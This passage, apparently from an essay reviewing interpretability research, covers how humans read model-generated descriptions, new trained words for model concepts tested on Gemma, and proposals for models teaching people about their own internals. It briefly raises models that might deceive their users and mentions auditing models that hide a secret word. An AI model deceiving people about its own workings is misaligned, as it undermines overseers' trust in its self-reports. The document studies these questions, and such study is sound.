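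The best evidence that human judgement helps is in choosing what to test next. In the Russian case, researchers saw a pattern in the descriptions, guessed that it came from faulty training examples and then found those examples. However, they were reading English and drawing on what they knew about how people train models. There was also no comparison group working without the descriptions, so the case doesn't measure how much the tool and the researchers' intuition each contributed.

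People may be able to get better at reading these descriptions with practice. They could judge which of a description's claims about a text are true, then check the text for immediate feedback. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already have rules of thumb, such as trusting repeated themes more than isolated details. But claims about the model's beliefs can't be checked this way, and learning to spot invented details about a text might not help readers spot invented claims about the model's motives.

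### New words for unfamiliar concepts

Even an accurate description has to use words that people developed for their own concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this encourages confirmation bias. If researchers call a unit a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume that it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the network's concept may be different.

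Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. To capture what Google's Gemma considers a good answer, the researchers had it write several answers to each request and score them. They then trained the new word so that Gemma, when asked for an answer of that kind, would favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers written with an instruction to be extremely "good" in this new sense, and 3.2 to answers written with the opposite instruction. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, so the researchers had learned something about Gemma's standards from the new word.

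In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and short answers. On average, a new word produced 92 per cent of the intended change in Gemma's answers. They also asked Gemma what each word meant and put summaries of its explanations into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries produced 83 per cent of the intended change, while the best single-word synonyms produced 39 per cent.

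A human judge would probably have rejected "lack", the synonym Gemma suggested for a word that meant single-sentence answers. But asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced the typical answer from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. A description can therefore look wrong to a person and still work, so intuition is a poor substitute for testing it.

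These experiments measured control over models, not whether people learned the new concepts or became less prone to confirmation bias. Learning a word for one of these concepts would not enable someone to recognise it in a list of activations.

### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people about itself through conversation. The model would track what the user knows, suggest examples and set quizzes. Unlike the grandmasters' chess lessons, these conversations could make clear which examples share a concept and respond to the user's mistakes.

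Kim and colleagues suggest testing the student by asking them to predict whether a concept applies to new cases, for example whether a particular neuron will be active. The model could therefore teach people to predict activations, though this is again the reverse of reading them. Kim and colleagues also imagine researchers changing a model's internals while it explains the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

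The paper contains arguments and hypothetical examples but no experiment. Its authors accept that the approach is less suitable for a model that might deceive its users, which is a serious limitation for safety research. They acknowledge that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes, so it would be hard for other researchers to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can check, and using language models as stand-ins for students during development. Stand-ins could speed up the design of lessons but couldn't show that people learn from the lessons.

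The wider field also has little evidence about how people should work with a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues include the subject in their list of open problems, asking how to visualise internals intuitively, whether live dashboards are feasible, how to balance simplicity and depth, and which interfaces would make auditors more effective.

A simple experiment could answer some of these questions fairly easily. One group of people could practise with transcripts alone, a second with transcripts and descriptions, and a third with both plus a display of the activations. The experiment would show that a trained eye adds something only if the third group did better than the second. Karvonen and colleagues have published their edited prompts and results, which could supply the questions, but their tools gave no advantage on them. The secret-word models would be a better place to start,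 because their activations contain information that the transcript doesn't.
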